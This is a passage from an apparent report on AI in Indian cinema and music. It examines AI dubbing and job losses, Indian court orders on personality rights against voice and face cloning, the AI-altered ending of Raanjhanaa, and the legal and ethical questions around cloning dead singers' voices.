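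The guidelines are largely what Mathur would want on this question. A company that uses AI to put a Japanese actor's performance into other languages needs a new licence and must pay extra. But the guidelines do not protect the foreign actors who would otherwise have dubbed it. A Mexican dubbing artist who loses work on an anime series, for example, does not benefit from the Japanese actor's larger fee.

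The union also has limited power at home. Registered newcomers earn a flat ¥16,000 per episode for at least their first five years, no matter how many lines they speak, and most need part-time jobs. Established actors seldom sue over clones of their characters, because the production committees that own the characters also choose the cast.

### Latin America and China

In February 2023, Fortune reported that AI dubbing was already directly affecting Latin American voice actors, while other voice actors were helping the companies developing it (Mollman, 2023). In July 2025, Mexican voice actors demonstrated in Mexico City to demand legal protection for their voices, and Brazilian dubbing artists have campaigned under the name Dublagem Viva ("living dubbing"). Most of the films and series they dub come from foreign companies that can have the work done elsewhere or by machine, so local protests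 need the support of a government or an audience to succeed. Viewers' mockery ended Amazon's English AI dubs of anime within days, faster than any union or court has acted.

In China, the people at risk include screen actors. Microdramas, serials made for phones with episodes of a minute or two, developed there, and companies have begun to generate them without cameras. Hindustan Times' *'A part of me was stolen'* (2026) reports complaints from actors that AI copied their faces, voices and performances for microdramas without consent, and describes wider fears for jobs. Actors who lose parts to invented faces cannot make the same complaint, though they lose the same work. Chinese law permits only unions affiliated with the official federation, which makes a strike like Hollywood's very unlikely. Indian actors may soon face similar problems, since the talent agency Collective has microdramas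 among its planned AI productions.

The Americans could stop production. The Japanese had less power to do so, but they made a narrow demand that nearly everyone in the trade could support. They also had agencies on their side, famous members, and fans who reported clones. Sasaki's union gathered some of its evidence from those fans. Indian voice artists could find similar allies among the viewers who complained about the voices in the *Ramayana* trailer.

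### New work and new entrants

Studios and AI companies reply that the technology creates work. Eline van der Velden, whose company created the AI actress Tilly Norwood, told an Indian audience in October 2026 that AI film would bring more jobs and make film-making more democratic, according to Sunrise Radio's *Eline van der Velden At NDTV World Summit* (2026). She wants AI actors to appear only in AI films, so that AI film would add to conventional film-making.

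AI has created some new jobs. *Ramayana* needed performers to supply mouth movements for its English version, and Collective's AI studio has more than 50 engineers. But Sodhi says that many of those losing work are in their forties or older, and that nobody changes profession overnight at that age.

Dipankar Mukherjee of Studio Blo says his company makes a fully AI-generated feature in 6 to 12 months, while a traditional animated feature takes two to three years. If the teams were the same size, each AI film would provide between a sixth and a half as much work, and producers would have to make roughly two to six times as many films to keep employment level. AI teams are probably smaller, which would raise that number. Because Indian cinema visits are falling, people would have to watch most of the extra films on phones and streaming services.

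The Japanese union hopes that licences will bring in income. With the trading house Itochu, it has planned an official database of several thousand performers' voices, which would match performers with companies that want to use their voices (Japan Actors Union, 2025). This could bring significant income to people with recognisable voices. But a company that just needs a pleasant narrator can use a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody, so it doesn't need to license the voice of the beginner who would have read its script.

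The claim that AI lets outsiders into filmmaking has better support. The director Shakun Batra told The Hollywood Reporter India that an 18-year-old in Madhya Pradesh without studios, actors or a budget will not wait ten years for permission to make a first film. The temple priest who made *Love You* is an example, though his film was cheap because he paid almost no one else to work on it.

It is less clear whether such newcomers can earn a living. Sceptics in the same article expect a few large platforms to take most of the money while many low-cost producers supply them, as happened elsewhere on the internet. Companies such as Reliance and Prime Focus already make the biggest Indian investments in AI film. Outsiders can now make a film without these companies' money, but they usually still need a platform or cinema chain to show it. There they will compete with other newcomers using the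 same tools.

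## Consent of living performers and directors

Under Indian law, the answer to Vishnu Manchu's question about who gives consent when AI recreates an actor depends largely on who makes the copy. Stars have repeatedly won court orders against strangers who cloned them, but in the best-known dispute with a producer, over the AI-made ending of *Raanjhanaa*, the producer released the altered film anyway.

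### Three sources of control

India has no statute that sets out personality rights. Judges have built them partly from privacy law, relying on a 1994 Supreme Court case about the life story of Auto Shankar, a convicted murderer, in which the court remarked that using a person's name or likeness without consent violates privacy. They have also borrowed from the law of passing off, which stops traders from presenting their goods as somebody else's. A performer holds these rights even if someone else owns her recordings, so she can use them against a stranger who makes a new song in her voice.

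Moral rights come from the Copyright Act and attach to a particular work or performance. Section 57 lets an author claim credit and object to changes that would harm his honour or reputation. Section 38B gives performers similar rights in their performances. An author who sells the copyright keeps his moral rights and cannot freely transfer them, as Goel, Goel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intellectual Property 2026*, a lawyers' guide. A playback singer could rely on section 38B if a label distorted a song she had recorded. The section helps her much less against a song made with a clone of her voice, because she never gave that performance.

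Performers and producers can agree to almost anything in a contract, but it binds only those who sign it and can't stop a stranger from cloning an actor. For Diwali 2021, the maker of Cadbury chocolate used machine learning to recreate Shah Rukh Khan's face and voice, with his agreement, in advertisements that promoted more than 2,500 local shops. *Spot the difference* (Mohanty, 2026) contrasts that campaign with the clones that stars now fight in court. A contract can limit what a producer does with a performance, but an actor who signs away every use may have consented to uses he later hates.

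### The Arijit Singh order

Arijit Singh, a leading playback singer in Hindi cinema, sued 38 defendants in 2024, including a placeholder for people he could not identify. The Bombay High Court's ruling in *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP and Ors* (2024) appears to be the first in India to deal directly with AI voice cloning, according to SpicyIP's *[PART I] Synthetic Singers and Voice Theft*, a post on an Indian intellectual property blog.

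Singh alleged that one platform held a data set of 456 of his songs and let anyone convert text, speech or a recording into his voice. The order calls the method "Real Voice Cloning (RVC)", probably a mistake for retrieval-based voice conversion. At four minutes each, the songs would last about 30 hours, far more than RVC needs to train a model. Deleting the data set would achieve little, because anyone with a few of Singh's songs could train another model.

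Other defendants made cloning even easier. Users of the website Jammable could submit a YouTube link or an audio file and get the recording back in Singh's voice. Two more sites explained how to turn typed text into speech in his voice. The founder of another company had posted YouTube videos showing the conversion step by step. Singh also sued a Bengaluru pub that had used his name and picture for an event, sellers of mugs and T-shirts with his face on them, and websites that let users make short looping clips of his performances.

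Justice R.I. Chagla heard only Singh's side because he accepted that warning the defendants would defeat the purpose of the application. He found provisionally that Singh's name, voice, photograph, caricature, image, likeness and persona were protectable. He explained that a claimant must be a celebrity, be identifiable from the unauthorised use, and show that the defendant used the trait for commercial gain. He also held that merely offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without their permission violates their rights. Without that finding, a cloning site could argue that its users made the songs.

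The judge's ban is wider than his reasoning. It covers Singh's "vocal style and technique", "vocal arrangements and interpretations" and "manner of singing", none of which the judge named among the traits he found protectable. It also forbids use for commercial gain, personal gain "and/or otherwise", although the judge's test requires commercial gain. The wording came from Singh's lawyers, and the judge granted most of what they asked for at that stage.

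He narrowed parts of Singh's request. He ordered the removal only of links that Singh had listed, not of all the infringing content the defendants had uploaded. The makers of the instructional videos could keep them online if they cut every reference to Singh. The domain names arijitsingh.com and arijitsingh.in were to stay locked until the court had heard the registrars. The order ran only until 3 September 2024, with a hearing due the day before.

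Singh also claimed that the defendants violated his moral rights as a performer under section 38B, but SpicyIP points out that the judge did not address this claim. The order contains no finding on the moral rights of performers or authors, although Goel and colleagues list it as a case in which a court applied section 57, the authors' provision, to harm done with AI. The case therefore supports using personality rights against voice cloning but leaves open whether section 38B protects singers when their cloned voices are used in songs they never sang.

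### From Asha Bhosle to Allu Arjun

The playback singer Asha Bhosle won a similar order from the same court in 2025. Her main target was Mayk Inc, an AI company she accused of offering cloned versions of her voice. Justice Arif Doctor relied on Singh's case and repeated its finding about conversion tools, according to Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court protects Asha Bhosle’s personality rights against AI misuse*.

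The judge gave Bhosle more practical help than Singh had received at first. He ordered the AI company and the sellers to get her written consent before using her voice or image, and to hand over cloned recordings and merchandise for destruction. YouTube had to remove similar AI-generated videos whenever she reported them. The platforms also had to give her the names, contact details, internet logs and payment details of the people behind the material so she could pursue them. Google's lawyers appeared in court. Some other defendants received notice but did not appear, which the judge thought strengthened her claim.

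Actors have used the same rights to stop a whole film. In early 2026 the Delhi High Court barred the release of *AI Love Story*, an AI-generated film that used the name and likeness of the Telugu actor Akira Nandan without his consent. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Delhi High Court Grants Interim Injunction Against AI-Generated Movie* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the order as ex parte, meaning the judge heard only the actor's side. A generated film can be made without the cooperation of the person it depicts, so an order like this may be an actor's only way to avoid appearing in one.

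In April 2026 the Telugu star Allu Arjun obtained the broadest protection so far, a Delhi High Court order requiring online sellers, AI companies and platforms to stop using his name, image, voice, dialogue and gestures, including his walk and the "Thaggede Le" gesture from the *Pushpa* films. Mohanty calls this order ex parte too, although the opening page of *Allu Arjun v. Frankly Retail Private Limited & Ors* lists lawyers for three of the defendants. Protecting the gesture raises a problem that protecting Singh's voice did not, because the gesture belongs to a character as well as to an actor, and the film's writer or director may have done as much to create it as Arjun did.

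### Delhi starts to narrow the right

In August 2026, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani of the Delhi High Court began to grant narrower protection. The online teacher Alakh Pandey asked for control over every attribute that anyone could identify with him. The judge protected him only against sexually vulgar content, unlicensed commercial use and impersonation, and warned that broader protection could extinguish parody and caricature, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi HC cautions against personality rights use to snuff out caricature, parody* (2026).

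A week later the Hindi film actress Janhvi Kapoor asked him to act against 6,884 web links. He ordered the removal of 552, about 8%, which were plainly pornographic or grossly vulgar, and told her lawyers to sort the rest. Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)* compares this with the case of her sister Khushi, which another judge of the same court heard the next day. The same lawyers had cut Khushi's list to about 170 links, but she won a single broad ban on exploiting her name, image and persona, including through AI.

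The narrower approach would still protect singers against most commercial cloning, since a site that charges for a singer's voice profits from it without a licence. But Justice Bhambhani dealt with the pornographic links immediately and postponed those involving commercial use. A singer whose voice is cloned for profit could therefore wait longer for relief than an actress in a sexual deepfake. A fan who posts an AI cover without earning money from it might be safe, unless he passes it off as the singer's own.

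To settle the scope of personality rights, Justice Bhambhani has since chosen three suits, those of Janhvi Kapoor, the actor Vivek Oberoi and Aaradhya Bachchan, a granddaughter of the film star Amitabh Bachchan. He compared the law to a block of clay from which he wanted to "chip off what I consider is not personality right". Srivastava (2026) reports in *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together* that the judge left Allu Arjun's suit for later.

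In October the lawyer Gautam Bhatia, appointed by the judge as an independent adviser to the court, argued against broad orders that bind unnamed people based only on a personality rights claim. Thapliyal (2026), in *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech*, reports that he also asked the court to protect satire, memes and fan work. The court has continued to issue new orders, and in November it protected the actress Kriti Sanon against sexually explicit AI content, impersonation and unauthorised merchandise, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Delhi High Court Protects Kriti Sanon’s Personality Rights* (2026). These closely match the three kinds of misuse in Pandey's case.

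### Artists who are not famous

Justice Chagla's test first requires a person to be a celebrity, which excludes most people who work in film and music. In May 2026 another Delhi judge, Justice Tushar Rao Gedela, refused to extend personality rights to every individual achievement. The case involved two rival education companies and the identity of a student who came first in a law school entrance exam, and he warned of "absurdity and incongruity", according to Punjab Kesari's *Delhi High Court cautions against over-expansive interpretation of personality rights* (2026). New Kerala's *Delhi HC to Pass Interim Order on Arjun Kapoor's Personality Rights Plea* reports that the court had remarked a week earlier that a common man does not come to court for these rights.

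That remark is true partly because the test requires proof of public fame, which gives ordinary people little reason to come to court. A guide singer, or a voice artist who unknowingly trains an AI voice, has no such fame, yet she may lose a larger share of her income to a clone than Singh would.

In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice artist surnamed Yin, who was not a celebrity. She had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed recordings to a software company, and her voice became a text-to-speech product that anyone could use. China's Civil Code protects a person's voice in much the same way as their portrait, and the court held that this protection extends to a synthetic voice if listeners can connect it with the real person through its timbre, intonation and manner of speaking.

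The media company owned the copyright in Yin's recordings, but the court held that this did not entitle it to license her voice for AI. She won an apology and 250,000 yuan in compensation. The distinction between the recording and the voice would be the most useful part of the ruling for Indian voice artists, who normally sell their recordings outright. A little-known artist may still struggle to prove that anyone recognises her.

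Indian judges could reach a similar result without abandoning the celebrity test. Bhatia told Justice Bhambhani that fame matters when the claim is about the commercial value of a person's image, but that courts should treat everyone alike in claims based on privacy or dignity. A voice artist could then sue over the copying itself, though she would probably recover less than a star, whose lost licence fee is much larger.

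### Human imitators and copies that stay online

The phrase "manner of singing" in Singh's order could cause trouble for human singers. A ban on using Singh's voice already covers voice conversion, which copies only his timbre. A ban on using his manner of singing also covers software that generates his phrasing, and people who sing like him. If Mohammed Rafi's family had held an order with this wording, a record label might have decided that the young Sonu Nigam's albums of Rafi's hits were too risky.

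The risk is limited for now, because the order binds only the defendants, although these include unidentified people, and no judge appears to have used it against a mimic. Singh has a reason to want the phrase, since a company could hire a good imitator and sell the result as a Singh song. A court could prevent that by protecting his manner of singing only when the seller uses his name or misleads listeners about who is singing. Playback singers have always learned from their predecessors, and a right that prevented this would harm the next generation of singers more than it would harm AI companies.

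This line of cases is less settled than it looks, because defendants have seldom contested the orders. Kumar (2026), in *[Part II] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, argues that a body of law assembled this way is "not settled, it is merely unopposed". Stars who win a temporary order have little reason to press for a trial. Vivek Oberoi's lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the actor had stopped giving him instructions, and the judge observed that Oberoi seemed to be evading the case after winning his order, which remained in force, according to Bar and Bench's *Vivek Oberoi evading proceedings after securing interim order in personality rights case*.

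In October 2026 the Delhi High Court went further than an interim order and gave final judgment for the actor Arjun Kapoor, ordering the removal of infringing links. Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Decrees Arjun Kapoor's Personality Rights Suit*, reports that the suit concerned commercial exploitation of his name, image and likeness. A final judgment carries more weight than an interim order, but only a contested hearing would require a judge to answer the strongest opposing arguments.

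Even a broad order may change little online. Weeks after Allu Arjun won one, Mohanty found that AI chatbot platforms were still hosting fake versions of him that claimed to bring the actor "to life". A court can order a company to delete a particular page, but a trained voice model is a small file that users can copy and upload elsewhere under another name. Orders like Bhosle's, which require platforms to act on later reports, suit this problem better, but the artist must still find each copy. Unlike a star, a session singer usually cannot pay someone to do this.

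### Labels on synthetic media

India's government has tried to make clones easier to spot. In February 2026 it amended its rules for online platforms to cover "synthetically generated information". Mohanty describes requirements for disclosure, watermarks and identifying data embedded in AI-generated audio, video and images. The amendments also give platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful material. In March the government proposed further measures, including labels that stay visible for as long as a video plays and better ways to trace the video's origin.

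A label can identify a voice as synthetic without showing whether its owner agreed, so an accurately labelled AI cover may still use the voice of a singer who would have refused. Labels would do more to settle suspicions such as Jatin Pandit's about the remake of his song, provided that the uploader was honest. The rules are aimed at online platforms and do not clearly cover films shown in cinemas, where audiences hear much of the converted dubbing.

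The proposed permanent label, placed across the whole picture, would make *War 2* look like a film without actors, although it contains real performances with altered lips. Some fans of *Ramayana* have already taken altered lips for a sign of synthetic voices. A useful label would have to distinguish altered lips from synthetic voices, which a single word such as "synthetic" cannot do.

### The new ending of *Raanjhanaa*

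The claimants in the personality rights cases all sued people to whom they had given no permission, but the director Aanand L. Rai and the actor Dhanush faced Eros, a company that already owned their film *Raanjhanaa*. Rai called Eros's plan to revive the film's dead hero with AI "artistic vandalism", according to The Week's *Eros responds to Aanand L Rai's statement* (2025). Dhanush said the new ending had "stripped the film of its very soul" and that Eros had gone ahead despite his clear objection, as AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *Is Bollywood cheating with AI?* (2025).

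Eros argues that the Copyright Act makes a film's producer its author and usually its owner, and that an owner may adapt the work. On this reading, Rai is neither the author nor the owner of the film he directed. Eros told The Quint that it holds all the rights, that it clearly labelled the new version, and that people controlled the AI. It also stressed that the original remains widely available, which answers the complaint that it destroyed Rai's film but not the complaint that it used his work in a way he rejected.

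Section 57 of the Act lets "the author" of a work object to its distortion, even after selling it. If the author of a film is its producer, then Eros, not the director, is entitled to object to a distortion of *Raanjhanaa*. This wording supports Vij and Ganesh (2025), who conclude that the Act leaves directors powerless against a producer's changes. Bar and Bench's *Remake or rip-off*, a media law column, argues that a director has moral rights even though the Act does not call her the author. Britain, the European Union and Australia recognise directors' creative authority, and Vij and Ganesh want India to do the same.

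The screenwriter, Himanshu Sharma, may have had a better claim than the director. He is the author of the script, which is a separate literary work, and an ending in which the hero wakes up contradicts what he wrote. He would still have to show that the change harmed his honour or reputation, and that he had not signed away the right to object.

Dhanush can point to section 38B, which lets a performer stop a modification of his performance that would damage his reputation. The section exempts ordinary editing and changes that producers make for technical reasons, but an AI-generated scene in which his character wakes up is neither. Damage to his reputation would be harder to show. His public complaint was about the damage to the film, and viewers who see a hero survive are unlikely to think less of the actor. Vij and Ganesh regard the requirement of reputational damage as the section's main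 weakness, since AI can show an actor doing something that he never chose to do but that doesn't embarrass him.

Dhanush's personality rights might give him a stronger claim. He is famous, viewers can identify him, and Eros sold tickets to a scene in which software moved his face, so the case meets all three parts of Justice Chagla's test. It differs from Singh's case in that Dhanush agreed to appear in the film, and a court would have to decide whether that agreement covers a scene made twelve years later from his image.

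Contracts would therefore probably decide the matter. Eros relies on waivers of moral rights in its existing agreements, according to SpicyIP's *Raanjhanaa on the Big Screen (Again)* (2025). Those agreements are not public, but such terms can be broad. A sample clause in Fenil and Bollywood's *The Raanjhanaa AI re-edit tangle* (2025), a blog's copy of a news article, gives the producer the exclusive right to make derivative works in "all Modes, Media and Formats", everywhere and forever. An altered ending easily counts as a derivative work. It is much less clear whether the clause also covers a new performance by a synthetic copy of an actor, since people drafting contracts around 2012 were unlikely to have had that in mind.

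Rai and Dhanush's best answer would be that a waiver this broad is invalid. The Act says that authors keep their moral rights after assigning the copyright, but it does not say whether they can promise never to use them. If courts enforced such promises, producers would put a waiver in every contract, and most moral rights in Indian film would have no practical effect. If a court refused to enforce the waiver, Dhanush would still have to prove harm to his reputation. Kirti Balasubramanian, a lawyer at the firm Trilegal, told Mohanty that courts now expect consent to be explicit rather than assumed. That principle comes from cases against outsiders, but applying it to producers would strengthen Dhanush's position considerably.

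Neither man appears to have sued over the ending. Eros later sued Rai and his company for ₹84 crore, alleging that they had exploited *Raanjhanaa* to promote his 2025 film *Tere Ishk Mein*. Directors thinking of challenging a studio's re-edit have to consider what the studio might claim from them in return.

Eros also had a commercial reason to stand firm. The Tamil version's occupancy rate at PVR Inox cinemas was about 1.5 times the 2025 average. Some viewers probably came because of the dispute and others because they liked the film in 2013, so only a simultaneous re-release with the old ending would have shown how much the new one added to ticket sales. Pradeep Dwivedi, chief executive of Eros's parent group, called the alteration an "exploratory baby step" and said the company was "significantly evaluating" the rest of its library for similar treatment, according to The Hollywood Reporter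 India's *Aanand L Rai On AI-Altered Ending of 'Raanjhanaa'*.

Rai now wants contracts to include a clause on AI alterations. Manish Porwal, who runs a talent agency, told Mohanty that celebrities "are not keen to give their AI rights at all", partly because nobody knows what to charge. Balasubramanian expects that artists will eventually license their voice, appearance and style separately. An actor could then let a studio convert his voice for a Telugu dub but not generate new scenes with his face.

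Such clauses will protect only directors and actors with enough bargaining power to insist on them, and only in future films. The old agreements apply to titles already in Eros's library. Many of the people who signed them have died, which raises the separate question of whether their heirs can object.

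## Voices and faces of dead artists

A living singer can refuse a clone, negotiate its terms or sue. After she dies, her relatives or record label must act for her. Indian courts have mostly held that personality rights end at death, so the people who make clones have largely decided for themselves whether to ask anyone's permission.

### One composer who asked and one who allegedly did not

For "Thimiri Yezhuda", a song in the Tamil film *Lal Salaam* (2024), A.R. Rahman used AI models of two singers who had often worked with him, Shahul Hameed, who died in 1998, and Bamba Bakya, who died in 2022 aged 42. According to Mohnish Singh in Eastern Eye, Rahman said that his team had asked both families for permission and paid them, and that he would have scrapped the idea if they had refused. He did not say how much they received. The label, Sony Music South, announced that this was the first time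 "in the industry" that a late legend's voice had been brought back, according to Udayavani's *Took permission, sent deserving remuneration* (2024).

The Telugu film *Keedaa Cola* had reached cinemas almost three months earlier, on 3 November 2023. The Tribune reported that its composer, Vivek Sagar, admitted in an interview later that month that he had used AI to recreate the voice of S.P. Balasubrahmanyam. Balasubrahmanyam, who died in 2020, was among the most famous playback singers in southern India. If Sagar's account is right, Sony's claim holds only for the Tamil industry.

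Balasubrahmanyam's son, the singer S.P. Charan, learned of the recreation only after the film's release, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SP Balu's son slaps legal notice to Keeda Cola filmmakers*. He sent a legal notice to the film's makers and to Sagar, The News Minute reported in *SPB's voice recreated through AI in Telugu film*. He wanted an apology, ₹1 crore in damages and a share of the royalties. South First's *SP Charan files case against Keedaa Cola director Tharun Bhascker* (2024) calls this a court case, but other reports describe only the notice, a lawyer's letter that often comes before a lawsuit. By 19 February 2024 Charan was complaining of a "lethargic response", according to 123telugu's *SP Balasubrahmanyam's son SP Charan is deeply upset with Keeda Cola team* (2024). No public report of an apology, a payment or a judgment had appeared by December 2026.

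In a statement, Charan's family welcomed the idea of giving his father's voice "a posthumous life" and complained only that the film-makers had used it commercially without consent. The two cases therefore differ in permission and payment, but neither family opposed the revival itself.

Some of Rahman's listeners opposed the cloning. One asked how a family's approval could count when many people are not close to their relatives even in life. Another said that the clones diluted the singers' small body of real work and took opportunities from beginners. Others looked forward to hearing Balasubrahmanyam's voice cloned next. A news agency picked these posts from social media, so they do not indicate how common each view was.

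### New lines for a dead screenwriter

The Malayalam film *Rekhachithram* (2025) recreates the making of a real 1985 film, *Kathodu Kathoram*. John Paul, who wrote that film's screenplay, died in 2022. The makers of *Rekhachithram* used AI to alter his lips in archive footage so that he appears to speak new lines. They also used photographs from Mammootty's earlier years to make him look decades younger.

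Software changed both men's faces, but only Mammootty, who is alive, could refuse, set conditions or tell an interviewer that he disliked the result. John Paul also appears as himself, in a scene based on real events, so viewers may think he really said the invented lines. Audiences are less likely to make that mistake about a playback singer because they know someone else wrote the words.

The Hollywood Reporter India found no discernible backlash, and the film earned more than ₹57 crore worldwide on a modest budget. This is weak evidence that audiences approve of giving dead artists new lines, because most of the curiosity was about the young Mammootty, and few viewers probably knew which of John Paul's words were new.

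Fans' AI covers have drawn sharper criticism. In September 2025 the Hindi playback singer Shaan called covers in the voices of late singers "cruel" and a wrong way to remember them, according to The Daily Guardian's *Shaan slams use of AI for cloning veteran voice* (2025). Rahman distinguishes between commercial and noncommercial use. He told the news agency PTI that some AI videos of politicians singing were fun, but that anyone who makes a commercial product should get permission and pay.

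### Umm Kulthum and Abdel Halim Hafez

In May 2023 the Egyptian composer Amr Mostafa released a teaser for a new song, "Aftkerlk Eih", in the voice of Umm Kulthum, who died in 1975 and remains one of the most admired singers in the Arab world. According to Egypt Independent, he said he had labelled the voice as AI, and many viewers asked to hear the whole song.

Mohsen Gaber, whose company Mazzika owns Umm Kulthum's catalogue, accused Mostafa of violating the company's rights, according to EnterpriseAM. Mostafa replied that he wanted to bring back great cultural symbols in general. Gaber's claim looks strong for her old recordings but weaker for this song, since Mostafa composed it himself. Umm Kulthum's family complained to Egypt's prosecutor general and within days reached a preliminary settlement with Mostafa, according to Tabikha (2023) in *Egyptian composer ends dispute with Umm Kulthum's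 family over AI rendition*. Mostafa "finally changed his mind", Al-Haggar writes in *How do Arab singers, musicians see rise of artificial intelligence in music?*, and later announced that he would use AI to create a voice.

The family has since threatened legal action over videos in which Umm Kulthum, who died in 1975, appears to sing songs by the young Egyptian star Wegz. They said that her fame rested on a unique musical style and that they would not let fabricated videos in another genre distort it, according to Roya News' *Umm Kulthum's family threatens legal action over "artificial intelligence" use*. Labelling the videos as AI-generated would not resolve this complaint, because the family objects to how the videos represent her, whether or not they deceive anyone.

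The heirs of Abdel Halim Hafez, another famous Egyptian singer, also complained about quality. An engineer, Mohamed al-Khouly, trained a model on Hafez's voice and used it to perform hits by the pop star Amr Diab. Hafez's nephew, Mohamed Shabana, called the result "a failed experiment, and a very bad one" and promised legal measures, according to Egypt Independent. A better clone would resolve the complaint about quality but might make the legal dispute worse, because more people would listen to it.

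### What Indian law leaves to the family

The leading Indian ruling is *Krishna Kishore Singh vs Sarla A Saraogi & Ors* (2023). Sushant Singh Rajput, a Hindi film star, died in June 2020, and his father sued the makers of *Nyay: The Justice*, a film that drew on his life. In July 2023 Justice C. Hari Shankar of the Delhi High Court refused to stop the film. He held that Rajput's rights of privacy, publicity and personality were "not heritable" and had died with him.

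The judge relied heavily on a case from Madras, where a niece of J. Jayalalithaa, the film star who became chief minister of Tamil Nadu, had tried to stop the biographical film *Thalaivi*. The Madras judges began with the rule that a defamation claim ends when the defamed person dies. They concluded that heirs cannot inherit a reputation as they would a house, and that personality rights therefore also end at death.

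The last step is the weakest, because defamation law protects a person's reputation, while a famous voice can keep earning money after its owner dies. In summarizing the law, Justice Shankar himself wrote that publicity rights protect a "proprietary interest" in the profits of fame. He also discussed a case in which the actor Amitabh Bachchan had transferred his rights in a jewellery campaign to the advertiser, Titan, which then stopped a rival jeweller from using his picture. Heirs normally inherit what a person could have sold, so the cases on selling these rights are hard to reconcile with the cases on inheriting them.

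The Rajput ruling may not settle the matter for clones, because it is an interim decision about a film that retold events from the news, which the constitution protects as free speech. A new song in a dead man's voice does not tell his story, so a future judge could treat it differently. So far, though, courts have continued to reject heirs' claims. In 2025 the Madhya Pradesh High Court refused to stop *Haq*, a film based on the case of Shah Bano, whose lawsuit established a Muslim woman's right to maintenance. Her daughter argued that she had inherited her mother's personality and moral rights, but the court followed the Madras judges in rejecting this.

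*The Fault in Our Fame* (Koul, 2025) contrasts that decision with one protecting the name of the industrialist Ratan Tata, who died in 2024. The Delhi High Court stopped a man from using Tata's name commercially because it was a "well-known personal name". Koul objects that the Trade Marks Act recognises only well-known trademarks, and that the two rulings together protect the dead according to their fame. If judges applied the Tata order to music, a producer could not sell a song in Balasubrahmanyam's cloned voice under his name without permission, but might still use the voice without naming him.

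Parliament has not filled the gap. In November, Verma (2026) wrote in *Borrowed Clothes* that Indian statutes still did not name personality rights.

Copyright continues after a singer dies, but it protects particular songs and performances. The table shows how the Indian Copyright Act and the Rajput ruling apply to a new recording in a dead singer's cloned voice.

| Right | Usual holder after the singer's death | How long it lasts | Can the holder block the new recording? |
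|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in old recordings | Record label | 60 years from publication | If it reuses a recording, and perhaps if the maker copied one to train the model |
| Copyright in tune and words | Composer, lyricist, their heirs or a label | 60 years after the author's death | If the clone sings an existing song |
| Performer's right | Singer's heirs, unless the singer signed it away | 50 years from the performance | If it reuses an old performance |
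| Personality rights | Nobody, on the Rajput ruling | Until death | No |

Under India's Copyright Act, a dead performer's family is in a weaker position than a dead author's. If a fan used a clone of Mohammed Rafi's voice to sing one of his old hits with obscene new words, the lyricist's heirs could object, because section 57 lets an author's legal representatives enforce the author's moral rights. Section 38B, which covers performers, contains no such provision for Rafi's children.

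Any performer's right in Rafi's songs will also expire soon. He died on 31 July 1980, so protection for even his last songs will end at the close of 2030. The right may not cover his songs at all, because India introduced performers' rights only in the 1990s. Copyright in his recordings published up to 1965 has already expired.

In June 2026, Rafi's family nevertheless signed a partnership with Eros that Webindia123's *Eros Music Worlds announces AI-powered music platform, partnership with Mohammed Rafi family* (2026) describes as "perpetual". Eros gains the family's approval and probably a promise not to object. Unless courts change their position, the deal does not let Eros stop a rival from cloning Rafi's voice too.

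Asha Bhosle obtained a court order against an AI company in 2025 and has since died. Under the reasoning in Rajput's case, the right protected by that order ended when she died, so the company could ask the court to lift it.

### The Chinese alternative

Article 994 of China's Civil Code lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over misuse of the person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. If none of them is alive, other close relatives may sue. Since the Code treats a voice much like a likeness, a family has good grounds to sue over a voice clone.

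Under a rule like this, Charan could have sued over *Keedaa Cola* without proving that he had inherited anything. Abdel Halim Hafez's nephew could not have sued, because the Code's definition of close relatives includes no one more distant than siblings, grandparents and grandchildren. Protection has no fixed term but lasts roughly two generations, or less if the singer had no children.

The Chinese rule gives relatives a right to object but does not make the voice property they can sell. A studio would still pay them, since their agreement removes the risk of a lawsuit. Indian families have no such leverage, and Rahman's payments in 2024 depended largely on his own sense of what was right.

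Koul agrees with the Indian courts that personality rights should end at death, because heirs could otherwise control how later artists interpret a dead person's life. A law could avoid most of that risk by covering only synthetic copies of the person's voice or face. An actor could then still play Jayalalithaa without her niece's permission.

### The case for revival

Film composers write for particular voices, and a singer's death ends the partnership. Rahman had worked with Hameed on films such as *Gentleman*, *Kadhalan* and *Jeans*, and one listener called it emotional to hear Hameed in Rahman's music again. Reviving a dead singer's voice is also less strange in India than elsewhere, because audiences there are used to playback singing, in which the voice they hear is not the actor's.

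Ordinary voice conversion reproduces a singer's timbre but not his phrasing, so "Thimiri Yezhuda" preserves Hameed's sound more than his art. That still has value to people who loved the sound, if the credits are honest. *Lal Salaam* lists Bakya and Hameed as playback singers. Rahman compares his song to films that brought back Gandhi, but such films credit the actor who plays him.

Families also have a financial reason to license a dead singer's voice. Bakya died at 42, and his family lost the fees from what might have been another twenty or thirty working years. Indian singers and composers often receive a single payment for a song, so heirs may get little from old hits even when labels still profit from them. Licensing the voice, which the label did not buy, gives the family an income.

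The same money could have gone to a living singer. Rahman told PTI that a technology is not worth having "even if it takes one job away", and his own song nearly fails that test because it gave two dead singers credits that newcomers could have had, though a guide singer would still have had a day's work. One such song does little harm, but a label with voice models of fifty much-loved dead singers could fill whole soundtracks without crediting a newcomer.

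Shahid Rafi, the singer's son, gives homage to his father as his reason for the deal. According to *Mohammed Rafi's Legacy Enters AI Era with New Music Platform*, he said his father was happiest on stage and the family had considered the plan carefully. The deal covers new recordings, a concert series and an academy in Rafi's name to train "the singers of tomorrow". The academy partly addresses the complaint about newcomers, but its graduates will have to compete with the invented singers that Eros launched on the same day.

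Some singers' own wishes also support revival. Many performers want people to hear them after they die, and some would be delighted to sing for a composer not yet born. A ban on all posthumous clones would override these performers' wishes to respect those of performers who would have hated the idea.

### Is the family's consent enough?

Rahman says he finds nothing objectionable in his song because the families agreed, and that it was "their right to say yes or no". He describes the voices as "personality assets" that now belong to the families.

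1. A commercial song in a dead singer's voice needs somebody's permission.
2. The singer can no longer give it.
3. The voice is an asset that passes to the family.
4. The owner of an asset may decide who uses it.
5. So if the family agrees and receives fair payment, the song is legitimate.

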